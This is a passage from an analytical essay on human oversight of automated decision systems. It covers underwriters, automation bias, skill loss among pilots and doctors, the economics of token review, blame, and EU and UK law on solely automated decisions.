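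The models had been trained on data from years in which nothing comparable had happened. The underwriters made smaller and shorter loans and lent less relative to the value of the car. Khoei argues that they could also anticipate layoffs and discount credit scores that relief programmes had inflated. In a separate comparison, fully automated lenders did worse than lenders that also used people, mostly on borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores and large loans relative to the car's value. The underwriters in the earlier experiment, which covered calmer years, had done worst on similar loans.

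People can cause rare disasters as well as prevent them. In the Chinese data, individual officers' contributions ranged from −27% to +11% of the amount lent. Chen and colleagues had capped the most extreme 1% of values at each end to limit the effect of outliers, so the true extremes were larger. In trading, the Citigroup employee who dismissed hundreds of warnings caused a $48 million loss with one override.

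A firm can judge the power to override individual loans separately from the power to take over or tighten the whole system. It might limit the first, because it has thousands of loan outcomes to learn from, and keep the second for when conditions change. The second power requires enough staff. When the pandemic began, lenders that used both automated and human underwriting moved more applications to their underwriters, but only modestly, because those underwriters were already busy and hiring more took time.

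## Why people stop using the power to override

Checking a machine's recommendation takes effort and helps only when the machine is wrong, so a sensible person checks less as the machine improves. Aghion and Tirole showed this for organisations with human subordinates, in the model they used to distinguish formal from real authority. Applying it to machines extends the model.

### Why a sensible person checks less

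In the model, a subordinate proposes projects and a superior has the right to decide. The superior chooses how much effort to put into learning about the projects. With probability *E* she learns what every project is worth and picks the best one for her, which earns her *B*. Otherwise she learns nothing and accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because a project she picked blindly could be much worse. The subordinate has something to propose with probability *e*, and his favourite project earns her α*B* on average. The parameter α measures how well their interests agree. In the simplest case, where only two projects are worth considering and one of them earns her nothing, α is the chance that his favourite is also hers.

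Superior's payoff = *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − cost of effort

A little more effort raises the first term in proportion to *B* and lowers the second in proportion to *e*α*B*, so it is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to her. Aghion and Tirole leave the cost general and require only that it rise ever more steeply. If the cost is *cE*²/2, a little more effort costs *cE*, and she does best by stopping where the two are equal:

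*E* = (1 − α*e*)*B* ÷ *c*

Take *B* = *c* = 1 and hold *e* at 0.98, so that there is almost always a proposal:

| Share of all cases | α = 0.6 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Superior is informed (*E*) | 41% | 7% |
| She overrules a bad proposal | 16% | 0.3% |
| She accepts a bad proposal | 23% | 4.6% |

Bad proposals fall to an eighth of their former number, but overrides fall to about a fiftieth. *E* is also her catch rate, because she corrects a bad proposal whenever she is informed. She has not neglected any duty. She accepts fewer bad proposals than before, spends less effort and is better off. But she misses 93% of the bad proposals that remain, so others can't rely on her to catch them.

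For a credit score, α would be the share of recommendations that an underwriter with full information would agree with. An underwriter usually sees the score before deciding how closely to read the file, but the formula assumes that both sides investigate at the same time. If the superior investigates only after receiving a proposal, her effort *E* no longer depends on *e* and falls from 40% to 5%, nearly the same result as when both investigate at once.

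Holding *e*, the subordinate's effort, fixed is more realistic for machines than for people. A human subordinate looks harder for good projects when his superior is less likely to overrule him, so in Aghion and Tirole's model the superior has to give up some control to encourage initiative. Checking a credit score less often doesn't make it more accurate, so the underwriter gains only the effort saved.

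The model also leaves out large losses. It assumes that accepting a bad proposal earns the superior nothing and loses her nothing, but a faulty trading algorithm can lose far more than a good one earns. If each bad proposal lost her 5*B*, she would choose an *E* of about 31% at α = 0.95, more than four times as much checking as without the loss. We should therefore expect people to keep checking where they would suffer from the error themselves. An underwriter doesn't bear the loss when the score rejects a good applicant, so he has less reason to check.

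### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the model, people look less because they choose to, but people also miss rare things when they are trying to find them. When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of visual searches that contained a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

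Suppose a reviewer with those miss rates checks 10,000 decisions. If half of them are wrong, she misses 7% of the errors, or 350. If 1% are wrong, she misses 30% of the errors, or 30. Fewer errors get past her when the machine is more accurate, but a manager who assumed she would keep catching 93% of them would have expected seven.

Researchers have several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues describe searchers who give up sooner, who want stronger evidence before calling something a target, or whose eyes are drawn less to the target's features. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people and attributed most misses to lapses of attention (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026).

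Many of these experiments use simple displays, such as a letter T hidden among Ls. An underwriter reading a file has more to think about, so the percentages don't apply to lending, though the effect probably runs in the same direction. In Anthropic's experiment, for instance, paid testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more prompts.

### Following advice that is wrong

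A reviewer who does look can still be swayed by the machine's answer. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their review as distinguishing complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from automation bias, a tendency to adopt it without checking independently. They explained both by how people divide their limited attention. People skip the independent check most often when they have many other things to attend to.

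According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users then overlook problems that the system fails to flag, and they act on its advice when it is wrong.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured the second kind in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system, with the sources it cited. After judging whether each source supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

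Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their answers and spoiled 23. In 48 decisions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%) and abandoned it in 17. Citations made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the sources behind CORA's wrong answer | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |
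| None supported it | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The groups are small, and convincing citations weren't assigned at random. A physician who was already unsure may have been more likely to find a source convincing and also more likely to change the answer.

The physicians also resisted good advice, failing to adopt the correct answer in 61 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and CORA was right. By these counts, CORA alone was right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by always following it. That makes over-reliance hard to discourage. The override is meant for keeping a correct answer against wrong advice, but on average these physicians lost more by resisting good advice than they gained by resisting bad advice.

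Published rates of automation bias also depend on the denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 out of 560. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians followed wrong advice in 35% of the cases where they had been right. Dividing those 17 cases by all 736 decisions would give 2.3%.

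### Too many cases and too little time

Aghion and Tirole extended their model to a superior with several subordinates who compete for her attention. If checking is as hard as assumed above, her chance of being informed about each subordinate's proposal is divided by the number of subordinates, so a 41% chance with one falls to about 4% with ten. When a decision is urgent, she also investigates only briefly, or approves the proposal without checking if her interests and the subordinate's are close enough.

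At the retailer that Fildes and colleagues studied, a forecaster who spent a 40-hour week on forecasts alone would have had about 22 seconds for each one. At that pace, a person can spot forecasts that look odd but can't investigate why.

Time pressure may affect the size of mistakes more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the pathology experts switched from a correct judgement to a wrong one about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, but with it their estimates were further from the truth. That finding is tentative because too few cases remained for a proper statistical test.

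Even without a deadline, a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

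### Unequal blame

In many workplaces an override also takes more effort than following the machine, because the person has to write down a reason and perhaps get a second signature. If the override turns out badly, that person has to defend it and can't point to the machine's recommendation, as someone who followed it could.

Suppose an underwriter believes with probability *p* that the score is wrong. Let *k* be the blame he would get for following a wrong score, *K* the blame for a wrong override, and *w* the work of justifying an override. If he only wants to protect himself, he overrides when:

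*pk* > (1 − *p*)*K* + *w*

If an underwriter is blamed equally for a wrong override and for following a wrong score, and overriding takes no paperwork, he overrides whenever he thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. The bank would want the same if both errors cost it the same. If following a wrong score brings only a tenth of the blame (*K* = 1, *k* = 0.1), he has to be 91% sure that the score is wrong before he overrides it. Paperwork as unpleasant as a twentieth of the blame for a wrong override (*w* = 0.05) raises that to 95%. An underwriter who is 80% sure that the score is wrong would follow it, and the record would look as if he had agreed.

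Blame also depends on which errors are discovered. A bank sees defaults but never learns whether a declined applicant would have repaid, so blame should discourage low-side overrides (approving applicants who score below the cutoff) more than high-side ones (declining applicants who score above it). Yet US mortgage lenders approved many of the applications that lacked a favourable recommendation, so the need to justify an override doesn't always deter it.

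The argument that people override less because they fear blame rests more on incentives than on experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, among other factors, but that doesn't show that fear of blame reduces overrides. Accountability could make reviewers more careful if the firm held them responsible for the final decision whether or not they followed the machine. Lenders also have a good case for requiring reason codes and capping override rates, since unexplained overrides can hide discrimination.

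### Skills that fade without use

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about skill. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has to watch a system that rarely fails and take over when it does, usually because something unusual has happened. Because automation handles the ordinary cases, operators get little practice before they face the rare, hard ones.

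Pilots made a similar complaint at a safety forum reported by Rosenkrans (2012), in *Top-Level Automation*. One attendee said that the industry expects crews to intervene manually during any malfunction but normally requires them to use the automation from takeoff until a few minutes before landing. David Woods, who studies complex systems at Ohio State University, said that researchers had warned in the 1990s that relying on pilots in this way would become less effective because the automation worked so well.

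Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls reasonably well. Only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director shows a pilot which control inputs to make.)

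The pilots did worse at navigation. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach. Only one completed the whole exercise without an error.

The researchers then introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that warns of them. The pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five pilots never checked the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 of the 16 let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. The pilots found it much easier to notice a problem than to work out what it was, and they need to know what is wrong to choose the right override.

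Attention seems to be part of the explanation. The pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was flying and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing and lose them if they don't. But the study had only 16 pilots, and it can't show how much skill anyone lost because it had no record of how well each had navigated before. The pilots whose minds wandered more may always have been weaker navigators.

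A before-and-after comparison in medicine has a disputed result. At the end of 2021, four endoscopy centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the tool. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

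A fall of six percentage points in three months is large for doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the statistical adjustments may not have fully corrected for this. The study also didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could affect how much they found.

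A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The figures are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
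|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had changed significantly from before to after. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a moderate change in that group. In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish result could reflect a habit of relying on the tool that disappears once the tool is gone.

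*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence about skill loss only in the Polish study. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's result reassuring. The evidence that doctors lose skill within months is therefore weak, and it offers little information about skill loss over a career, which is closer to the pilots' situation.

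### Remedies and whether they work

Practice may do little for fading skills if it is the wrong kind. Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The researchers suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't teach pilots to diagnose new ones. They recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, or closer monitoring of the automation, though they doubt that people can get much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

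The Polish centres accidentally tested rotation, in which people alternate between working with the machine and without it, because the AI tool was on or off depending on the date of the examination. In the period analysed after the tool was introduced, the doctors performed 734 colonoscopies with it and 648 without it. If the fall in detection was real, doing nearly half the work unaided didn't prevent it. Rotation may still have helped, but there was no group that used AI every day to compare with.

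A firm can also require people to reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this means the superior no longer chooses how much effort to make. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, but they abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so it is unclear how many more they would have abandoned otherwise. The requirement also uses up the time the machine was supposed to save. A less demanding option is to encourage people to question the recommendation, which helped loan officers in the field experiment *The Power of Disagreement*.

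Forcing people to search more slowly or thoroughly has a poor record. Becker and colleagues review attempts to make people wait before answering, to show them half the display at a time, and to point out the areas they haven't looked at. None of these reduced the low-prevalence effect. One study removed it by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, but the effect came back in another study when people then had to decide whether that item was a target. A reviewer who must approve or refuse always has to make that second decision.

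Adding known targets works better, because it makes targets less rare. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials with a known target and told the students after each one whether they had found it. The students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed rare. In earlier work by Wolfe's group, bursts of frequent targets were the only one of seven remedies that helped, but they also raised false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

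When the students had to look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter grew with the number of added trials that contained it. If reviewing loan files works the same way, a bank that adds forged payslips to its underwriters' queue will make them better at spotting forged payslips, but perhaps no better at noticing that two people with the same name have been mixed up in the score. Such seeded errors also add work. In the experiment, the 50 extra trials increased the workload by a fifth.

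A second reviewer may help less than one would expect. Becker and colleagues found that studies disagree on whether a second searcher reduces the effect. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests one reason. With α = 0.6 and the other values used above, two superiors who split the gain from a good decision would each be informed 17% of the time. At least one would be informed 31% of the time, compared with 41% for a superior acting alone. If each received the full gain, at least one would be informed about 50% of the time. A firm that adds a second reviewer therefore needs to ensure that each reviewer has their own reason to look.

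Rewards can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when targets carried unequal rewards than when the rewards were equal. But how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than its reward.

If people avoid overriding because it exposes them to more blame than following the machine does, a remedy would be to ask them to explain their decisions on some of the recommendations they accept, as well as on those they reject. Following the machine could then need defending too. None of these experiments tested this.

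## When buyers' demand for human control survives only on paper

Buyers of automated systems ask for human control for at least three reasons. They may want someone to catch the machine's errors, they may dislike handing over a decision they can't change, or they may want a person who will answer for the result. These demands cost different amounts to meet. A bank that wants errors caught has to pay for an underwriter's time, while one that only wants someone to answer for the loan may need only a name on the file.

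A screen with "approve" and "reject" buttons can satisfy all three kinds of buyer, so you can't tell from the product which kind bought it. Surveys that ask companies whether they require human oversight of their AI agents have the same problem, because a company that pays for careful checking and one that only wants a signature can both truthfully answer yes. It would be more informative to ask how long reviewers spend on each case, or what the company would do if it learned that they caught almost nothing.

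### A small amount of control satisfies people

Experiments suggest that people want to feel in control. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human.

The same researchers then tested whether people would be more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its output (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016). In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test. Accurate estimates earned a bonus of up to $5. Most participants could choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which the researchers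 told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much change the researchers allowed:

| Change allowed per forecast | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
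|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. A change of 2 percentiles can reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles by at most 2, or about 11%. Yet being allowed that change was enough to make the model acceptable to many people, and they didn't even use all of it.

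A third study, with 818 people, measured satisfaction and later choices after people had used the model and learned how well they had done. People who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who had to accept the forecasts unchanged. For a second round, 30% of those who had been able to make changes chose to use the model with no changes, compared with 12% of those who hadn't. Having had some control apparently made people more willing to give it up. However, those who had to accept the model's forecasts had made none of their own, so they got no feedback on how bad theirs might be, which may explain part of the gap.

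Limited control also produced better forecasts. In the second round, people who adjusted the model within the 10-percentile limit were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, those who adjusted it freely by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgement by 24.5. People had chosen these methods themselves, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, a firm whose staff distrust a good algorithm could reasonably let them adjust its forecasts within a narrow range.

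The same result suggests that buyers' satisfaction is poor evidence that they have control. Reducing the change people were allowed to make from 10 percentiles to 2 had no detectable effect on how many accepted the model. A vendor could probably limit its customers' control in a similar way without losing many of them.

The participants in these experiments weren't professional forecasters, had no information that the model lacked, and had little money at stake. People also want control over forecasts made by other people. In a further study, the option to make small changes raised the share of participants who relied on another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share who relied on an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. The control that Dietvorst and colleagues offered was always real, however small, so their experiments don't show how people would respond to a button that did nothing.

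### What a review is worth to the buyer

A buyer who only wants errors caught can calculate whether review pays for itself. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in a given case, *d* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, *L* the loss avoided by catching one, and *c* the cost of reviewing a case. Review pays if:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the machine is wrong in 2% of cases and each error costs $1,000. The buyer can pay for a proper review, or for someone to click "approve" after a glance:

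| Per case | Proper review | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $8.00 | $0.50 |
| Share of errors caught | 30% | 2% |
| Losses avoided | $6.00 | $0.40 |
| Net result | −$2.00 | −$0.10 |

A buyer who only wanted to catch errors would pay for neither a careful review nor a signature. But a signature may satisfy a law that requires a human decision, or reduce the firm's liability by putting a person's name on the file. If that is worth more than $0.10 per case, the signature is worth buying.

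Proper review would need a legal value above $2 to be better than nothing. But if a signature satisfies the law equally well, buyers gain $1.90 more per case by choosing the signature, whether the legal value is $1 or $100. Stronger demand for human involvement therefore doesn't make buyers choose proper review. They will choose it only if its value, under the law or to their own customers, is at least $1.90 more per case than that of a signature.

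As machines improve, the signature becomes more attractive relative to proper review. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, proper review still costs $8 per case but avoids only $1.50 in losses, while the signature avoids $0.10. The signature's advantage grows from $1.90 to $6.10 per case. In practice it would probably grow slightly more, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer.

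Price competition can then remove proper review even where it saves more than it costs. Suppose each error costs $2,000, so that proper review avoids $12 in losses for $8. Two vendors both advertise "human review of every decision". One employs careful reviewers and adds $8 to its price, and the other adds 50 cents. A buyer who can't tell the difference has no reason to pay the extra $7.50. The first vendor has to prove that its reviewers are better, cut its costs or lose the business.

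The buyer's *L* can also be much smaller than the total harm. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it might lose $200 in profit while the applicant loses a house purchase. With *L* at $200, proper review is worth $1.20 per case to the bank, so the bank would buy less review than the applicant would want.

Large losses reverse the result. With an error rate of 2% and a catch rate of 30%, an $8 review pays for itself once an error costs more than about $1,333. If the machine is wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the threshold rises to about $26,700. Even at that rate, a firm approving a $100,000 payment that it can't get back should pay for the review, because it would avoid $30 in expected losses, compared with $2 for a signature. Whether the action can be undone matters as much as its size. If the firm can cancel a mistaken order for $50, it has little reason to spend $8 checking for the mistake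 first.

The calculation therefore favours reviewing a few cases carefully and openly automating the rest over quickly signing off on all of them. But it leaves out good decisions that reviewers wrongly reverse. If they reverse 1% of these at a cost of $100 each, review costs about $0.98 more per case. The calculation also assumes that the buyer knows *p* and *d*, and many buyers know neither. And a firm that would go bankrupt after losing $10 million may ignore any loss beyond that, because others would bear it.

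### Who takes the blame

Part of a signature's value is that it gives people someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

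One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a valve that had opened to release pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained out. Emergency water couldn't get through because workers had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

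The operators had no direct reading of the water level they needed. Because another tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water. They then overrode the automatic safety system and shut off the remaining emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but wrote that, "except for human failures", it would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made things worse, but objects that blaming human error leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks.

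Certification can build this division of blame into a system. By the standards Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as it did on Air France flight 447, the autopilot hasn't malfunctioned, so only the pilot can have failed. US regulations also make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft's operation and the "final authority" on it, however much of the route the computers fly.

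Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Investigators looked at whether she had been watching a video, so some of the blame may have been fair. But Uber had assigned her to watch a system that seldom needed her, which people do badly.

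Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The machine indicated that it hadn't delivered a dose when it had, so technicians' only sign of the fault was patients' pain. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first, and by then investigators had blamed the manufacturer's software.

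The comparison suggests why a reviewer's signature is useful to a firm. A technician whose screen showed nothing wrong has a good defence, but a reviewer who approved a decision has left a record suggesting they could have stopped it. The firm can point to that record even if the reviewer had five seconds and no useful information. A reviewer would therefore be wise to refuse the job on those terms.

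Elish wrote about press coverage and public opinion, not legal liability. She also chose a handful of famous accidents, so her cases don't show how often the wrong person gets blamed. Financial regulators have sometimes held the firm responsible. In the Citigroup case, the UK regulators fined the firm and didn't name the trader. When regulators do that, a person's signature gives the firm much less protection.

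### Policies that rely on a person in the loop

Governments are large buyers of automated systems, and they also write rules for other buyers. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world and found three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Green's main objection |
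|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions that are "solely" automated | 20 | By the letter of the rule, any token human involvement avoids it |
| Stress that people keep discretion | 14 | People often override good advice and follow bad advice |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients are hard to achieve or don't help |

Requirements for human control usually include the power to disagree with the algorithm, an understanding of how it works, and a willingness to weigh all the relevant information. Green cites evidence against relying on each of these. For example, most judges already have the power to disagree, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

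From this, Green also concludes that a requirement for human oversight can do harm by making a poor algorithm seem safe to adopt. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it called the algorithm a "second opinion" that required human review. After police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man because of a mistaken facial-recognition match, the police chief and the three companies that had produced the system blamed the investigators. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so a reviewer would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green argues that police shouldn't use such a system at all.

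Green's most pointed example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, it has to influence judges, and the court's assurance that it didn't affect Loomis's sentence doesn't cover later cases.

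Green also objects to judging oversight by how often people disagree with the machine. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree too often, the decisions may count as solely automated. A firm could satisfy that test while making its decisions worse. If a machine made 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 200 of them wrong, and the firm told reviewers to reverse 5% at random, they would correct about 10 errors and create about 490. The total would rise from 200 errors to about 680.

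The evidence supports the claim that requiring a person to decide doesn't guarantee better decisions, but Green goes too far if he means that people can't oversee algorithms. An evaluation he cites, of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Some suppliers and bail judges have also improved on a machine's recommendations.

His remedy fits the narrower claim. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it wants it, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get approval after a public review. This would turn a vague promise of human control into something an outsider could examine. The process would be slow, though, and evidence about how reviewers perform with a new system is hard to get before anyone has used it.

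### What a rarely used right is good for

Green's review covers the judgements people make when an algorithm produces a decision. An override right that reviewers seldom use then can still be valuable at other times.

Appeals are the clearest case, because they direct attention to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose 20% of contested decisions are wrong, compared with 2% of all decisions, and a careful reviewer catches half of those errors. At $1,000 an error, reviewing an appeal avoids $100 in losses on average, which could justify spending far more than $8 on someone's time. The firm can leave most decisions unreviewed and still correct some of its worst mistakes. But Green notes that appeals put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to object.

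The power to shut a system down can also be worth keeping for a crisis, as when OpenAI halted training in 2026. But it loses its value if nobody knows when or how to use it, as happened at Knight Capital.

Supporters of a nominal right may also argue that it makes proper review easier to restore. The Chinese small-business lender brought people back after about two years of fully automated decisions, which suggests that a firm that controls its own process may not need such a right. A company that buys decisions from a vendor might find it harder to restore review, especially if its contract gives it no right to see or change individual cases. For that buyer, keeping the right in the contract could be worthwhile even if nobody uses it now.

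None of these uses requires a person to sign every decision. A firm could drop the signatures and still provide appeals, a tested shutdown procedure and a contractual right to intervene.

### How the law separates real involvement from a signature

The buyer's calculation depends on whether the law counts a signature as human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals only when they rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A firm that can show that a person took part can therefore argue that the decision wasn't solely automated.

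Official guidance rules out the crudest version of that argument. According to Green, the group of EU data-protection authorities that interpreted the GDPR wrote that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wrote that a decision doesn't fall outside Article 22 just because someone has "rubber-stamped" it. Both expected the reviewer to weigh the other relevant information and to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

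In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the CJEU treated a credit score as itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's description of what lenders did in practice. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads the judgment as covering lenders whose staff took part, because those staff followed the scores nearly every time. On that reading, a record of following the scores can outweigh the staff's formal right to disagree with them.

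The court set no percentage, so it's unclear how often lenders must depart from a score to avoid drawing strongly on it. Article 22 restricts automated decisions whether or not they are accurate, so a lender can't easily defend near-total agreement with the score by arguing that the score is usually right.

Uber notified several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there was no personal contact with them and that they lost substantial income. Uber said the deactivations were final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It argued that people had been involved in the decisions. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this and found, on the facts, that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, as the EU agency Eurofound reports in *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection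 rights*. The court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

These two cases expose firms in different ways. A bank whose staff read every file could still lose because they almost always follow the score. A platform could lose because its reviews are superficial, even if its staff sometimes reverse a decision.

The UK has since put the distinction into legislation. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force on 5 February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. The Act doesn't define "meaningful". With Parliament's approval, ministers can make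 regulations stating that particular kinds of case do or don't count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could therefore make the test stricter or declare that a fairly limited review is enough.

The Act applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on entirely automated processing if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity counts whether or not anyone takes it, so authority that is almost purely formal meets the test.

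For most organisations, the Act also changed the consequences of admitting that a decision is automated. Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT, writing about the ICO's consultation on the new rules, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" (*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). A firm may now make significant decisions automatically, though tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

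This change could reduce the number of empty reviews. Under the old rules, a firm could use a token reviewer to avoid a prohibition, but now it can avoid only the cost of the safeguards. Some firms may decide to automate openly and spend the money on appeals. In its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the campaign group Public Law Project objected that the change removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where sensitive data is used. The change could therefore reduce both false claims of human control and human control itself.

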